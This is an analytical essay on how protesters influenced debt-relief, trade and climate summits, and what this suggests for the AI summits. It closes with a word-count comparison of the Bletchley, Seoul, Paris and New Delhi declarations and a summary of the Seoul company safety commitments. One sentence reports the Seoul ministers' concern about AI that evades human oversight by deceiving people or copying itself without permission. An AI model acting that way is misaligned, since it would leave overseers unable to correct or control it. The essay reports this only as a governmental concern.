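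The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and several rich countries had already created the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) initiative in October 1996. It offered partial debt relief to countries that followed approved economic policies for some years. Busby's 2007 study of the campaign, *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry*, describes this first scheme as mainly the work of Britain's finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, and the World Bank's president, James Wolfensohn. Development charities had a background role. By July 1998 only Uganda had completed the process.

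On 16 May 1998, while the G8 leaders were meeting in Birmingham, the campaigners formed a human chain around the city centre. *The Economic Bondage of Debt and the Birth of a New Movement* (Pettifor, 1998), an account from inside the campaign, puts the crowd at more than 70,000, while Busby puts it at 50,000. Britain, as host, replied on behalf of the leaders the same day in a statement published by the G8 (1998), which called the protest "truly impressive" and promised "speedy and determined implementation" of HIPC, so that all eligible countries could be in the process by 2000.

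The promise that all eligible countries would join by the year 2000 was already three weeks old, though the campaign had reason to celebrate it because it matched the millennium deadline. Researchers at the University of Toronto obtained a draft of the communiqué dated 26 April, published as G8 Research Group's *Draft Communiqué* (1998), which contains the same words. G8 ministers repeated them on 9 May, in conclusions kept by "The World and Japan" Database (1998). Gordon Brown, by then Britain's finance minister, had launched the target in September 1997 as part of a policy called the Mauritius Mandate. Clare Short, the minister for international development, told Parliament that the policy had the same overall objective as Jubilee 2000 (Hansard, 1998).

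Two parts of the debt paragraph changed between April and the final communiqué. The leaders added "interim relief measures whenever necessary", which would help countries while they waited. They also agreed on a sentence asking governments to forgive old aid loans. The draft had put that sentence in square brackets, the usual sign that delegations had not agreed. The human chain can't have produced the target, which was already in the April draft, but the chain and the two years of campaigning before it may have helped bring about these changes. An official who knows that tens of thousands of people are coming to ask about debt has a reason to offer something new.

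British ministers said as much. Short told Parliament that Jubilee 2000's work to raise awareness "has helped us to get agreement" in Birmingham, according to another written answer in Hansard (1998). USINFO's *G-8 Chairman's News Conference on Summit Conclusions* records that Tony Blair, the prime minister, described a particular effort to agree a text on development, a subject that had attracted much public interest. These statements are weaker evidence than a memo from the negotiations would be, because ministers like to thank friendly campaigners. Short also credited the campaign only with helping Britain get its own policy through.

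Blair slightly overstated the result of the Birmingham summit. He told the House of Commons that the leaders had "all agreed" to forgive the aid debts of reforming poor countries (Hansard, 1998). The communiqué only calls on countries that have not forgiven these debts to do so "or take comparable action". But Blair also said that the government was not satisfied with what the summit had achieved.

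### Cologne, 1999

The campaign made the same demand the next year, and governments moved much further. Before the June 1999 summit in Cologne, Britain, the United States and Canada led the effort to expand HIPC. Germany had long been reluctant, but Gerhard Schröder, who became chancellor in late 1998, softened its position. The pope endorsed debt relief in January. In March, Clinton announced a plan that contained most of what the leaders agreed to in June. Before the summit, Jubilee 2000 released a report, reproduced by the Global Policy Forum, in which the leaders appear to be competing to promise improvements, with sums of $50 billion and $70 billion in discussion.

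About 30,000 protesters ringed the summit, fewer than in Birmingham. The official plan by the G7 Finance Ministers (1999) offered an additional $27 billion of relief on debts of $71 billion, both in net present value, meaning what the future payments are worth today. The ministers lowered the level of debt that counted as sustainable from 200–250 per cent of a country's yearly exports to 150 per cent. They raised the share of commercial debts that governments would forgive from 80 per cent to 90 per cent or more. They also wanted the IMF and World Bank to reduce debt payments sooner, and supported the sale of up to 10 million ounces of the IMF's gold to help pay for the relief.

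The ministers described their plan as "faster, deeper and broader debt relief". According to Busby, Jubilee 2000's main complaint about the first HIPC scheme was that it was not fast, broad or deep enough. Researchers who use process tracing look for similar wording like this as evidence of influence. It isn't conclusive, because the campaign document that Busby cites has no date and the campaign could have taken the phrase from officials.

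The official position changed more clearly on campaigners' demands about how to spend the money freed by debt relief. Halifax Initiative's *The Köln Debt Initiative* (1999), by a Canadian coalition of NGOs, recalls that in 1996 officials had asked NGOs not to add social goals to the scheme because it could not support them. The Cologne plan tied relief to spending on health and education, and called for consultation with civil society in the indebted countries.

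Critics thought the Cologne offer would free little real money. The Third World Network, a research and campaigning group based in Malaysia, counted $207 billion of debt owed by HIPC countries, of which about $100 billion was not being repaid anyway. By its reckoning, the offer roughly equalled the money that creditors had already given up on. That objection was sound in 1999, but the scheme did later free real money. Busby reports that 22 countries had qualified for more than $24.5 billion of relief by March 2007, and that the share of government revenue that HIPC countries spent on debt payments fell from 23.5 per cent in 1998–1999 to 11.7 per cent in 2005.

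Busby asks why the G7 countries (the G8 without Russia) agreed to debt relief, and why some were keener than others. One rival explanation is cost. Britain and Canada, which led the way, were owed the least by the poorest countries, $3.1 billion and $0.7 billion. France and Japan, among the most reluctant, were owed $13 billion and $11.2 billion. Busby accepts that cost explains part of the pattern. But it does not explain why the countries made a new agreement in 1999, three years after the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) initiative, which many officials thought should have more time.

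Busby's own explanation combines cost with two other conditions. The campaign's message had to fit a country's values, and the "policy gatekeepers", the few people able to block the policy, had to support it. Jubilee 2000 framed debt in religious terms, so Busby uses religious belief as a measure of fit. The message fitted and the cost was low in Canada, Italy, Britain and the United States. The cost was high in France, Japan and Germany, and of these three only Germany had a good fit.

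This sorting depends on narrow margins. Busby counts a country as religious if over 50 per cent of people call themselves religious, and France scored 49.97 per cent against Britain's 51.5. A country's cost is high if it was owed more than 14.3 per cent of the G7 total, and Germany was owed 14.6. Small survey errors could put France or Britain, two of the seven countries, in a different group. Busby concedes that the general pattern matters more than the exact line.

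The close studies of the United States and Japan are more convincing, because Busby interviewed people who made the decisions. Congress had to approve the American money, so several committee chairs could have stopped it. The campaign was never a mass movement in the United States, and its national rally in April 2000 drew 6,000 people. Larry Summers, the treasury secretary, told Busby, "We could have not done it, and it wouldn't have been a political disaster." Campaigners instead told finance-minded politicians that the debts would never be repaid anyway, and appealed on religious grounds to conservatives such as Senator Jesse Helms. Helms, who had compared foreign aid to throwing money down ratholes, changed his mind after meeting the singer Bono. Other opponents gave way when churchgoers in their districts complained. Congress approved $435 million in October 2000.

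In Japan the religious message had little appeal. Campaigners and other governments presented debt relief as a test of whether Japan was a responsible member of the international community, which mattered a great deal to Japanese officials. Just before it hosted the G8 in July 2000, Japan agreed to cancel all the debts owed to it directly.

Busby also notes in passing that Jubilee 2000 held its biggest protests in Britain, where they were least needed because the finance minister already agreed with them. The British protests make more sense as help for a host that had to persuade others than as an attempt to persuade Britain.

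### Genoa, 2001

In July 2001 the G8 met behind steel fences in the middle of Genoa. Well over 100,000 people came to protest, for causes ranging from debt relief to abolishing the G8. On 20 July a police officer shot and killed Carlo Giuliani, a 23-year-old protester. The next night police raided a school where activists were sleeping and beat dozens of them. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the police had tortured one of the people in the school.

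The violence in Genoa pushed the protesters' demands out of the news, and it changed where leaders met. The next summit, in June 2002, took place in Kananaskis, a resort in the Canadian Rockies. Later hosts chose an island off the coast of Georgia, a golf hotel in Scotland and a German seaside resort. Hosts were also responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to leaders' long-standing complaints that the summits had grown too large.

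It is not clear that holding G8 summits in remote places ended protest's influence on them, as it should have if protest worked mainly by confronting leaders outside the meetings. In June 2002, the month of the Kananaskis summit, rich countries pledged another $1 billion for debt relief. Busby attributes the pledge to falling commodity prices, which had left the indebted countries with less income than the Cologne plan assumed, rather than to street protest.

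### Gleneagles, 2005

Britain hosted the G8 at the Gleneagles golf hotel from 6 to 8 July 2005. Make Poverty History, a British coalition of charities, unions and churches, had three demands, according to the Center for Global Development's *Have We Made Poverty History?* (2006): trade justice, dropping the debt, and more and better aid. On 2 July more than 225,000 people marched in Edinburgh, about 40 miles from the hotel, according to Oxfam (2005), a coalition member. Oxfam also claims that over 2 billion people watched the Live 8 concerts the same day. The Independent puts the audience at three billion, nearly half of humanity at the time, but neither figure can be a count of actual viewers.

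The G8 acted first on debt, and went furthest on it. It agreed to cancel everything that countries that completed the HIPC process owed to the World Bank, the IMF and the African Development Bank, potentially $57.5 billion by Busby's figures. G8 finance ministers had settled this in London on 11 June, three weeks before the march, so the march could only have discouraged leaders from backing out. Earlier pressure could still have mattered, because the campaign had been running since the start of the year and Jubilee 2000 had prepared the ground for longer than that.

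The leaders promised to double aid to Africa by 2010. They expected yearly aid to all developing countries to rise by around $50 billion, with at least $25 billion of that for Africa. Britain, the host, had again moved early. G8 Research Group's *Final Compliance Report* (2006) notes that Blair had made the UN's development goals a priority from the first days of planning, and that Make Poverty History added to Britain's sense of responsibility. Oxfam agrees that Britain signalled early that Africa would be central.

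Because the aid pledge set an amount and a deadline, its failure could be measured. By 2010 donors had raised aid by $30 billion, $19 billion less than promised, according to OECD figures reported by The Hindu. Africa had received $11 billion of the $25 billion it was promised. The OECD attributed only a little over $1 billion of the gap to lower national incomes after the financial crisis. ONE, a campaign group that Bono helped to found, reported that the United States, Canada and Japan had set modest targets and exceeded them, while France and Germany had set ambitious targets and were likely to deliver about a quarter of what they had promised. Italy had cut its aid to Africa. Global Policy Forum's *G8 Falls Short on Development Aid* (2010) reports that the G8's own account, published that year, named the countries responsible.

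Campaigners made much less progress on trade justice than on their other two demands. It was the vaguest of the three, and it would have cost farmers in Europe and America the most. It also depended on the WTO round that ministers launched in Doha and never finished.

### Who carried the demand

| Meeting | What campaigners wanted | Who took it up inside | When governments settled the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
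| Seattle, 1999 | Many things, from stopping the round to labour standards | The United States, on labour standards | They agreed on no text |
| Doha, 2001 | A sentence putting public health before patents | 71 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries | During the last night |
| Birmingham, 1998 | Cancel unpayable debts by the end of 2000 | Britain | The main target was in a draft three weeks before the protest |
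| Cologne, 1999 | The same | Britain, the United States and Canada | Most of the plan was public three months before |
| Genoa, 2001 | No shared demand | No government, for the protest as a whole | Does not apply |
| Gleneagles, 2005 | Debt relief, more aid, trade justice | Britain | The debt deal came three weeks before the march |

In the four cases where governments put a campaign demand in writing, at least one government inside the meeting already supported it or had adopted it as its own, and the protests helped that government persuade the others. It is therefore hard to say how much the campaigners added, since a host that wants debt relief will push for it anyway. The best evidence that they added something comes from Cologne, where governments reopened a three-year-old scheme, and from the American vote afterwards, where Busby can name the politicians who were persuaded and the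 arguments that persuaded them.

The American unions had the support of the host of the Seattle conference but still lost, because governments that could block the decision thought the demand would hurt them. Precise demands seem to have done better, though it is hard to separate the effect of precision from that of cost. A minister can accept or refuse a sentence on patents or the cancellation of a loan on a particular day, but not "trade justice", which would also have cost rich countries more. The precise demands also usually came from groups that had spent years on their subject and knew the officials, so precision may partly be a sign of experience.

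These are also famous cases, and famous cases lean towards victories. The pattern may therefore describe what success looks like without predicting it.

These lessons apply only with care to the AI summits, which negotiate no binding rules. At the WTO, poor countries could block a deal over patents because nothing passed without their consent, whereas the Paris AI statement went ahead without the United States and Britain. A government that takes up a group's demand at an AI summit therefore has less to bargain with. Opponents also have less reason to resist, since a sentence in a declaration commits them to little. Campaigners may therefore find it easier to influence the wording of a declaration but harder to win anything beyond that.

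The G8 is the closer comparison to the AI summits, but its promises often came with sums and dates that the OECD could check five years later. The same eight governments also met every year, so Jubilee 2000 could take the demands left unmet at Birmingham to Cologne. AI campaigners face a longer and changing list of governments. They also face company executives, who sat in the room with the leaders at Bletchley, whereas drug companies at Doha had to work through governments.

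The biggest difference between the debt campaign and the AI protests may be how much governments are asked to give up. Even for France, the largest creditor, the debts owed by the poorest countries came to 0.9 per cent of a year's national income. Some of the AI protesters want an international halt to the most powerful models, which would mean giving up a technology that governments count on for growth and military strength. In Busby's scheme that is a hard case, and it would need gatekeepers who cared more about the danger than about what they would lose.

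## Climate summits: rights of access and their limits

At the WTO and the G8, governments decided how close campaigners could get to the negotiators. The UN climate talks have had standing rules for admitting outsiders since the 1990s, so they are a good test of how much permanent access matters.

The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty that governments agreed in 1992. The nearly 200 countries that have joined it, known as its parties, meet each year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The host usually changes each time, as it does with the AI summits, but the admission rules stay the same.

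### Getting a badge

Under Article 7 of the treaty, any organisation qualified in climate matters may attend as an observer unless at least a third of the parties present object. According to guidance from the UNFCCC (2025), an applicant must be non-profit, be a legal entity in its own right, and submit a year's accounts and a list of its donors. Individuals, companies and political parties cannot apply. The treaty's secretariat checks the documents, and the parties admit the organisations it recommends, usually on the first day of the next COP. The parties have never refused a recommended organisation, according to UNFCCC's *How to obtain observer status*.

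An organisation needs to be admitted only once, but the secretariat warns that this can take several years, and sometimes six or seven. If the AI summits had the same rules and backlog, PauseAI, which began in 2023, might well still be waiting for admission.

In February 2015, Climate Policy Info Hub counted 1,758 NGOs admitted as observers. A UNFCCC secretariat background note from about 2022 puts the number at 2,902. The NGOs sort themselves into nine "constituencies": business, environmental groups, farmers, Indigenous peoples, local governments, researchers, trade unions, women's groups and young people. Each constituency has contact people who pass on official information, propose speakers and help distribute tickets for small meetings.

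Business is on that list because a trade association can be non-profit even if all its members are companies. An oil industry association can therefore become an observer, although an oil company cannot.

Organisations admitted as observers may not get enough badges. For the Glasgow summit in 2021 (COP26), NGOs and intergovernmental organisations together nominated 30,201 people and received 10,270 places, of which 9,529 went to NGOs. Of the observers who attended, 73 per cent came from the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes Canada and Australia, and 8 per cent came from Africa. Belonging to the right network also helps organisations get into restricted meetings. When the secretariat is short of staff, two networks hand out the environmental groups' tickets for these meetings, but 82 per cent of the environmental organisations in Glasgow belonged to neither.

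### Which rooms observers can enter

| Setting | What observers can do |
|---|---|
| Plenary sessions of all the parties | Attend, and make short statements through their constituency |
| Contact groups, where delegations discuss drafts | Attend, and sometimes speak at the end if time and the parties allow |
| Informal consultations | Attend the first and last meetings where no contact group exists, unless the parties close them |
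| Private talks between delegations or leaders | Nothing, unless a government has put them on its own delegation |

Observers lose access as the bargaining gets more serious, and they never have a vote. In Glasgow the nine constituencies made 58 statements in two weeks, about six each, the highest total of the four summits from 2017 to 2021. Groups can also book rooms to meet delegations privately, though delegations have priority and the secretariat may cancel a booking at the last minute. These private meetings are probably more useful than the statements, judging by what Sénit found in the talks on the development goals.

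Protests inside the venue also need permission. The UN does not in principle allow demonstrations on its premises, but the secretariat and UN security staff can approve small ones in advance, taking into account whether the media can see them.

### Copenhagen, 2009

The Copenhagen summit (COP15) in December 2009 severely strained these rules. About 120 heads of state came for the last days. The venue, the Bella Center, had a fire limit of 15,000 people, and government delegations alone eventually numbered 10,591. Registered observers came and went freely in the first week, but the organisers began to ration NGO passes in the second and issued only 300 for the final Thursday and Friday, as McGregor (2011) recounts in *Disenfranchisement of Countries and Civil Society at COP-15 in Copenhagen*. An essay in the magazine Humanist Perspectives describes thousands of invited delegates locked out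 in sub-zero weather.

The sociologist Dana Fisher, in *COP-15 in Copenhagen* (2010), blamed the lockout on the rise in registrations, poor planning by the Danish organisers and the secretariat, and "the merging of movements". By merging, Fisher meant that climate justice activists, who favoured confrontation, had joined the environmental groups that usually attended. Fisher thought that an online call to storm the Bella Center contributed to the decision to limit NGO access.

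McGregor, who attended for civil society with one of the 300 passes, accepts the point about planning but rejects the rest. McGregor attributes the restrictions to the fire limit and the security around 120 leaders, and says the Danish police could easily have stopped anyone from storming the building.

The fire limit explains why some people had to stay outside, but not why most of them were from NGOs. The secretariat's later note suggests a more mundane reason than fear of protest. Conference badges show a participant's type but not their purpose, so when security staff need to clear space for leaders, they can only exclude a whole type. Observers are the obvious choice because the meeting can go on without them. A threat to storm the building could still have made that choice easier, but only the organisers' own records could show how much it mattered.

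Many of the excluded got back in as members of official delegations. Governments including the United States and Australia added NGO delegates to theirs, and the Chinese list included two people from Greenpeace and one from WWF. Official delegations grew by 2,550 people between the first count and the final one, and McGregor suggests that over 2,500 of these may have been NGO delegates. That is surely too high, because the leaders also brought staff, but an uncertain but large number of campaigners ended the summit with better access than observers normally have. This access depended on a government's goodwill, and groups without a friendly government stayed outside.

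Access of either kind would have made little difference to the text. The Danish prime minister gathered leaders of 25 countries to negotiate a declaration. When they failed, President Obama agreed a shorter one, the Copenhagen Accord, with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Even the European Union was absent from that meeting. Seven countries objected in the closing plenary, starting with Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, and the conference "took note" of the Accord instead of adopting it.

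McGregor argues that the seven delegations might not have dared to object to the Accord without strong support from campaigners. In the first week, observers held a noisy demonstration inside the venue for Tuvalu's proposal of a new, binding protocol, but they did so in the afternoon, after Tuvalu had made its speech that morning. Tuvalu feared for its existence and hardly needed campaigners to tell it that the Accord was too weak. McGregor's claim would be stronger with testimony from one of the seven.

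### The 1.5°C goal

Tuvalu and the campaigners also took the same side in the argument over how far to limit global warming. In 2009 the big emitters were prepared to discuss a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial levels. That September the Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group of low-lying countries, called for a limit well below 1.5°C, because rising seas could make some of its members uninhabitable at 2°C.

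The campaign group 350.org took its name from its target of 350 parts per million, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air that it considered safe. The actual concentration was already about 387. On 24 October 2009 the group held over 5,000 events in 181 countries. By its own count, 112 countries had endorsed its target by the end of the Copenhagen summit. Bill McKibben, one of its founders, admitted that they were not the right countries. The EU, the United States, China and India had not endorsed the target.

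The Copenhagen Accord kept to 2°C and mentioned 1.5°C only as something to consider in a review by 2015. Scientists who took part in that review concluded that governments should treat 2°C as an upper limit and not as a safe level. In Paris in December 2015, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, assembled a coalition of rich and poor countries that backed 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement commits governments to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

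It is hard to say how much of this the campaigners achieved, because they and the islands made their demands at about the same time and each cited the other's support. The islands would almost certainly have asked for 1.5°C anyway, and unlike the campaigners, they could propose wording or withhold consent. The campaigners' most plausible contribution was in richer countries, where they could make 2°C look like a choice to let some nations drown. Testing this would mean finding ministers in Europe or the United States who changed their minds between 2009 and 2015, and asking whether they had listened to the campaigners, the islands or the scientists. The 1.5°C figure was also easy to concede, since governments promised only to make efforts towards it and faced no penalty for failing.

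### Loss and damage

Researchers have studied the campaigners' role more closely in another of the vulnerable countries' demands, which concerned "loss and damage". The term means harm from climate change that people cannot avoid or adapt to, such as land lost to the sea. Poor countries and many NGOs wanted the Paris Agreement to treat it separately from adaptation, and Article 8 does so.

Allan and Hadden (2017), in *Exploring the framing power of NGOs in global climate politics*, attribute part of this to NGOs beginning to present loss and damage as a matter of justice. That framing raises the question of what the countries that caused the warming owe to those who suffer from it, whereas repairing damage is a technical matter of insurance and warning systems.

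Allan and Hadden describe two ways this helped. It attracted media attention, which made it more embarrassing for governments to leave the issue out of the agreement. It also created alliances among NGOs and with vulnerable countries, which strengthened their bargaining position. They call these mechanisms persuasion and coercion, and do not claim that the NGOs' advocacy was enough to produce the result.

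Part of the alliance may be older than the change of message. The secretariat's note, drawing on Allan's later research, shows that more groups concerned with subjects such as Indigenous rights, women's rights and global justice began attending around the time of the 2007 Bali summit. McGregor also dates the alliance between campaigners and vulnerable countries to Bali. So the justice message may have drawn in new groups, or new groups may have brought the message with them. Either way, the observer rules helped, because a development charity that had never worked on climate could join and keep attending.

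Other researchers explain the agreement with much less reference to NGOs. Writing in New Security Beat, one of two academics who traced how governments talked about loss and damage calls the agreement a story of "language and ambiguity". Rich countries at first strongly resisted the Warsaw International Mechanism, the body governments created for loss and damage in 2013, but could accept it once the wording was vague enough for each side to read in its own way. Calliari explains the milestones in a thesis on the same negotiations by the different kinds of power that countries held.

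The ambiguity account can fit with Allan and Hadden's if pressure got governments to negotiate and the vague wording let them sign. But it counts against the idea that governments were persuaded. If rich countries signed because they could read the article as being about insurance, nobody had convinced them that they owed anyone justice.

The details of the Paris texts support that reading. As the consultancy Climate Focus (2016) explains, action on loss and damage is to be "cooperative and facilitative". Governments asked the Warsaw mechanism to set up a clearing house for information on insurance and to develop recommendations on displaced people. They also stated that Article 8 gives no basis for liability or compensation. The justice campaign won its article, but not recognition of the debt that the word "justice" implied. At the 2022 summit in Egypt, governments agreed to create a fund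 for loss and damage, but as voluntary support rather than compensation. Groups with permanent observer status could pursue the demand at all the summits from Paris to Egypt.

### Belém and Antalya

The rules protect observers inside the UN's part of the venue, while the host's police and courts control the streets. At the Belém summit (COP30) in Brazil in November 2025, tens of thousands of people marched through the city. Indigenous protesters had forced their way into the venue a few days earlier. The three previous hosts, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, had tolerated hardly any protest outside the venue.

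The next summit, COP31, took place in Antalya in November 2026. Türkiye hosted it and Australia led the negotiations. A month before it opened, Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye* (2026) accused the Turkish authorities of arbitrarily arresting and prosecuting people involved in environmental protests. On 26 October, Human Rights Watch and the Turkey Litigation Support Project wrote to several UN human rights experts. Turkey Litigation Support Project's *Urgent action letter* (2026) summarises the two groups' demands, including that Türkiye stop such prosecutions and protect peaceful protesters from police violence.

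The march went ahead on 14 November. Police searched everyone who joined and put the crowd at more than 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Thousands rally against COP31 as climate talks hit midpoint* (2026). The Turkish news site bianet put it at about 5,000 in *Peoples' Climate Summit opens with global climate march in Antalya* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *LGBTQ+ Activists Defy Crackdown To Join COP31 Climate March* (2026) describes foreign campaigners forming a protective cordon around Turkish marchers, some of whom carried rainbow flags two months into a crackdown on LGBT people. The Turkish marchers had to stay in the country, unlike visitors with UN badges, who could go home a week later.

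Access was also limited inside the venue. Most accredited journalists could not enter the leaders' summit because UN and Turkish officials had chosen a small press pool, according to bianet's *COP31 Leaders’ Summit opens amid accreditation crisis* (2026). The host could also invite guests at its own discretion. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) counts 92,934 people registered to attend in person, of whom 14,285 were "host country guests", more than the 13,388 observers. Belém had only 1,324 host country guests. The Antalya figures are provisional, and some guests may not have attended.

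Campaigners object most to the fossil fuel industry's presence. In Belém one participant in 25 was a fossil fuel lobbyist, according to a count cited by the Turkish activist site Enternasyonal Dayanışma in *COP31 fosil yakıt şirketleriyle dolu!* (2026). For Antalya, the coalition Kick Big Polluters Out instead counted delegates from companies and associations in any industry with especially bad records of lobbying against climate policy. Its *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) lists about 500 such delegates, roughly one in 185 of those registered, from 103 groups, 60 of them in fossil fuels. The lower figure does not mean that the industry's share fell, because the Antalya count leaves out fossil fuel lobbyists whose groups had milder records.

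Governments gave 222 of those delegates "overflow" badges, which are for guests outside the official team, and put another 31 on their negotiating delegations. The host invited 45. The remaining 203 came on NGO badges, under the same rules that admit Greenpeace. According to Gulati (2026), in *COP31*, Transparency International found that 19 per cent of all national delegates chose not to disclose their relationship with whoever nominated them.

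Campaigners want rules on conflicts of interest, and in the meantime they put pressure on governments one at a time. Sabido (2026), in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*, credits that pressure with a fall in the number of lobbyists that EU governments brought. Pressure may explain the fall elsewhere, but it did not work in Italy, which brought 50, up from 12 in Belém, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations*. The claim also comes from the people who applied the pressure, so it needs confirmation from a government that it left lobbyists at home because of them.

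The Antalya summit overran by two days and ended without its main political text, the "Antalya pact". According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours, and the draft had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. The Third World Network, an accredited observer, blames the EU. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) write that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, which pushed many developing countries beyond what they could accept.

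In neither account did observers decide the outcome, though many had demanded the same reference that the EU insisted on. bianet's *COP31* (2026) reports a statement in which the organisers of the counter-summit in the city condemned governments for failing to mention fossil fuels and did not treat the collapse of a weak text as a success.

The Third World Network published an account of the closed negotiations online within two days of their end. Groups that attend every year know the delegates, recognise old wording when it returns, and can tell the public which government blocked what. Outsiders at the AI summits have nothing comparable. The Paris and New Delhi drafts are known mainly through EU documents, and each host can drop groups that the last one invited.

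Rules like the UNFCCC's would give unions and AI safety groups that continuity. They would also admit the technology companies' trade associations, and the host could still invite as many of its own guests as it liked. They would not have let a union into the negotiations on the Paris AI statement, because officials had settled its wording days before the summit opened.

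## What the declarations say about safety, rights and work

If campaigners changed the agenda of the AI summits, the texts that governments endorsed should show some trace of it. The main texts are the Bletchley Declaration (2023), the Seoul Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement (both 2024), the Paris Statement (2025) and the New Delhi Declaration (2026). Comparing them shows what governments added, softened or left out from one summit to the next, but not who persuaded them. A sentence on jobs, for example, could have come from a union, a business association or a minister facing an election.

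The endorsers also varied between declarations. The Paris declaration is the only one the United States did not endorse, so some of the differences between the texts may reflect what it would accept.

### Counting the words

The table shows how many times certain words occur in each text, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets. The counts use the copies published by the UK government, the Australian Government, the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the Embassy of India in Belgrade. For the leaders' text from Seoul, they use the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). All the counts exclude titles, headings and the lists of endorsers at the end.

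Related forms count as the same term, such as "safe" and "safety" or "inclusive" and "inclusivity", but "safeguard" and the verb "sustain" do not count. "Rights" covers every kind of right, including intellectual property. "Work" covers jobs, employment, employees, the workforce, workplaces, working conditions and labour markets, but not phrases such as "work together".

| Word | Bletchley (1,135 words) | Seoul, leaders (about 680) | Seoul, ministers (about 1,770) | Paris (about 795) | New Delhi (about 890) |
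|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 8 (7.0) | 2 (2.9) | 13 (7.3) | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, safety | 15 (13.2) | 12 (17.6) | 25 (14.1) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
| Risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 22 (12.4) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rights | 3 (2.6) | 1 (1.5) | 4 (2.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| Work, jobs | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 3 (1.7) | 5 (6.3) | 2 (2.2) |
| Inclusive | 6 (5.3) | 5 (7.4) | 6 (3.4) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
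| Sustainable | 3 (2.6) | 3 (4.4) | 4 (2.3) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
| Innovation | 2 (1.8) | 5 (7.4) | 7 (4.0) | 3 (3.8) | 4 (4.5) |
| Civil society | 1 (0.9) | 1 (1.5) | 2 (1.1) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |

In the New Delhi column, only two of the ten rows, work and innovation, have any entries. The present-harms camp's causes (rights, inclusion and sustainability) disappeared along with the safety camp's (safety and risk). The word "voluntary", which is not in the table, occurs ten times in the New Delhi text.

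The leaders in Seoul used "safe" and "safety" at a higher rate than anyone at Bletchley, yet they hardly described any danger. Five of their 12 uses occur in a slogan that joins safety to innovation and inclusivity, and four more are in the names of summits and documents. One of the ministers' 25 uses refers to "social safety nets", meaning welfare. These counts are too small for a difference of one or two words to be meaningful, though a fall from 15 uses to none is.

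### Two paragraphs at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration covers the concerns of both camps in adjoining paragraphs. The first covers AI already in use. Governments acknowledged that AI poses significant risks in the areas where they said it operates, including housing, employment, health and justice. They said that human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy, among other matters, need attention, and called all of them "critically important".

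The next paragraph deals with frontier AI. Governments warned of deliberate misuse and loss of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The paragraph contains the only use of "catastrophic" counted in the table: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Governments called both kinds of danger urgent but made plans only for frontier AI. On bias and privacy, they welcomed efforts in "existing fora and other relevant initiatives" without saying which. On frontier AI, they set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies to deal with them. They also resolved to support an international research network and to return to the subject at future AI Safety Summits. A rights group could quote the earlier paragraph on bias and privacy to a minister, but could not ask about progress on any promised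 action.

The safety campaigners did better, though they got nothing close to the pause some of them wanted. Governments endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and left each country to classify risks under its own laws.

### Frontier risks after Bletchley

The Seoul ministers described the dangers more precisely than the governments at Bletchley had, although they never used the word "catastrophic". They wrote of AI that could help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and of AI that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They accepted a role in identifying thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions, and planned to have proposals on them ready before the Paris summit.

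Velasco and colleagues, writing shortly before Paris, sorted the summits by scope. Bletchley dealt with the safety of advanced AI, Seoul added its opportunities, and Paris was going to add topics that have little to do with advanced AI, such as the future of work. In the Paris Statement, governments added the new topics but dropped the safety of advanced AI. The statement has no passage on frontier AI. Of its six uses of "safe" and "safety", two are in lists of desirable qualities, one is in a list of subjects for discussion, two are in a sentence praising the earlier summits, and one is in a remark that economic benefits depend on "Trust and Safety". The only risk it names is to "information integrity", which is roughly the risk of disinformation.

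At Bletchley, governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the potential risks of frontier AI. In New Delhi, they endorsed a similar sentence, noting that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence has "security aspects" in place of risks and "important" in place of "especially urgent", though the drafters may not have been working from the Bletchley text.

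Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* argues that safety still played a part, and cites the declaration's passage on secure, trustworthy and robust AI. That passage has its own heading, but it recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions without naming a danger they should prevent.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The most specific promises on frontier risks came from companies. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit. Its main obligations were to:

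- assess the risks of its most capable models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them;
- decide in advance how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one;
- assign responsibility and resources inside the company for carrying this out;
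- publish information about its progress, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

In the strongest clause, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below their thresholds. No government made such a promise in any of the five texts. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

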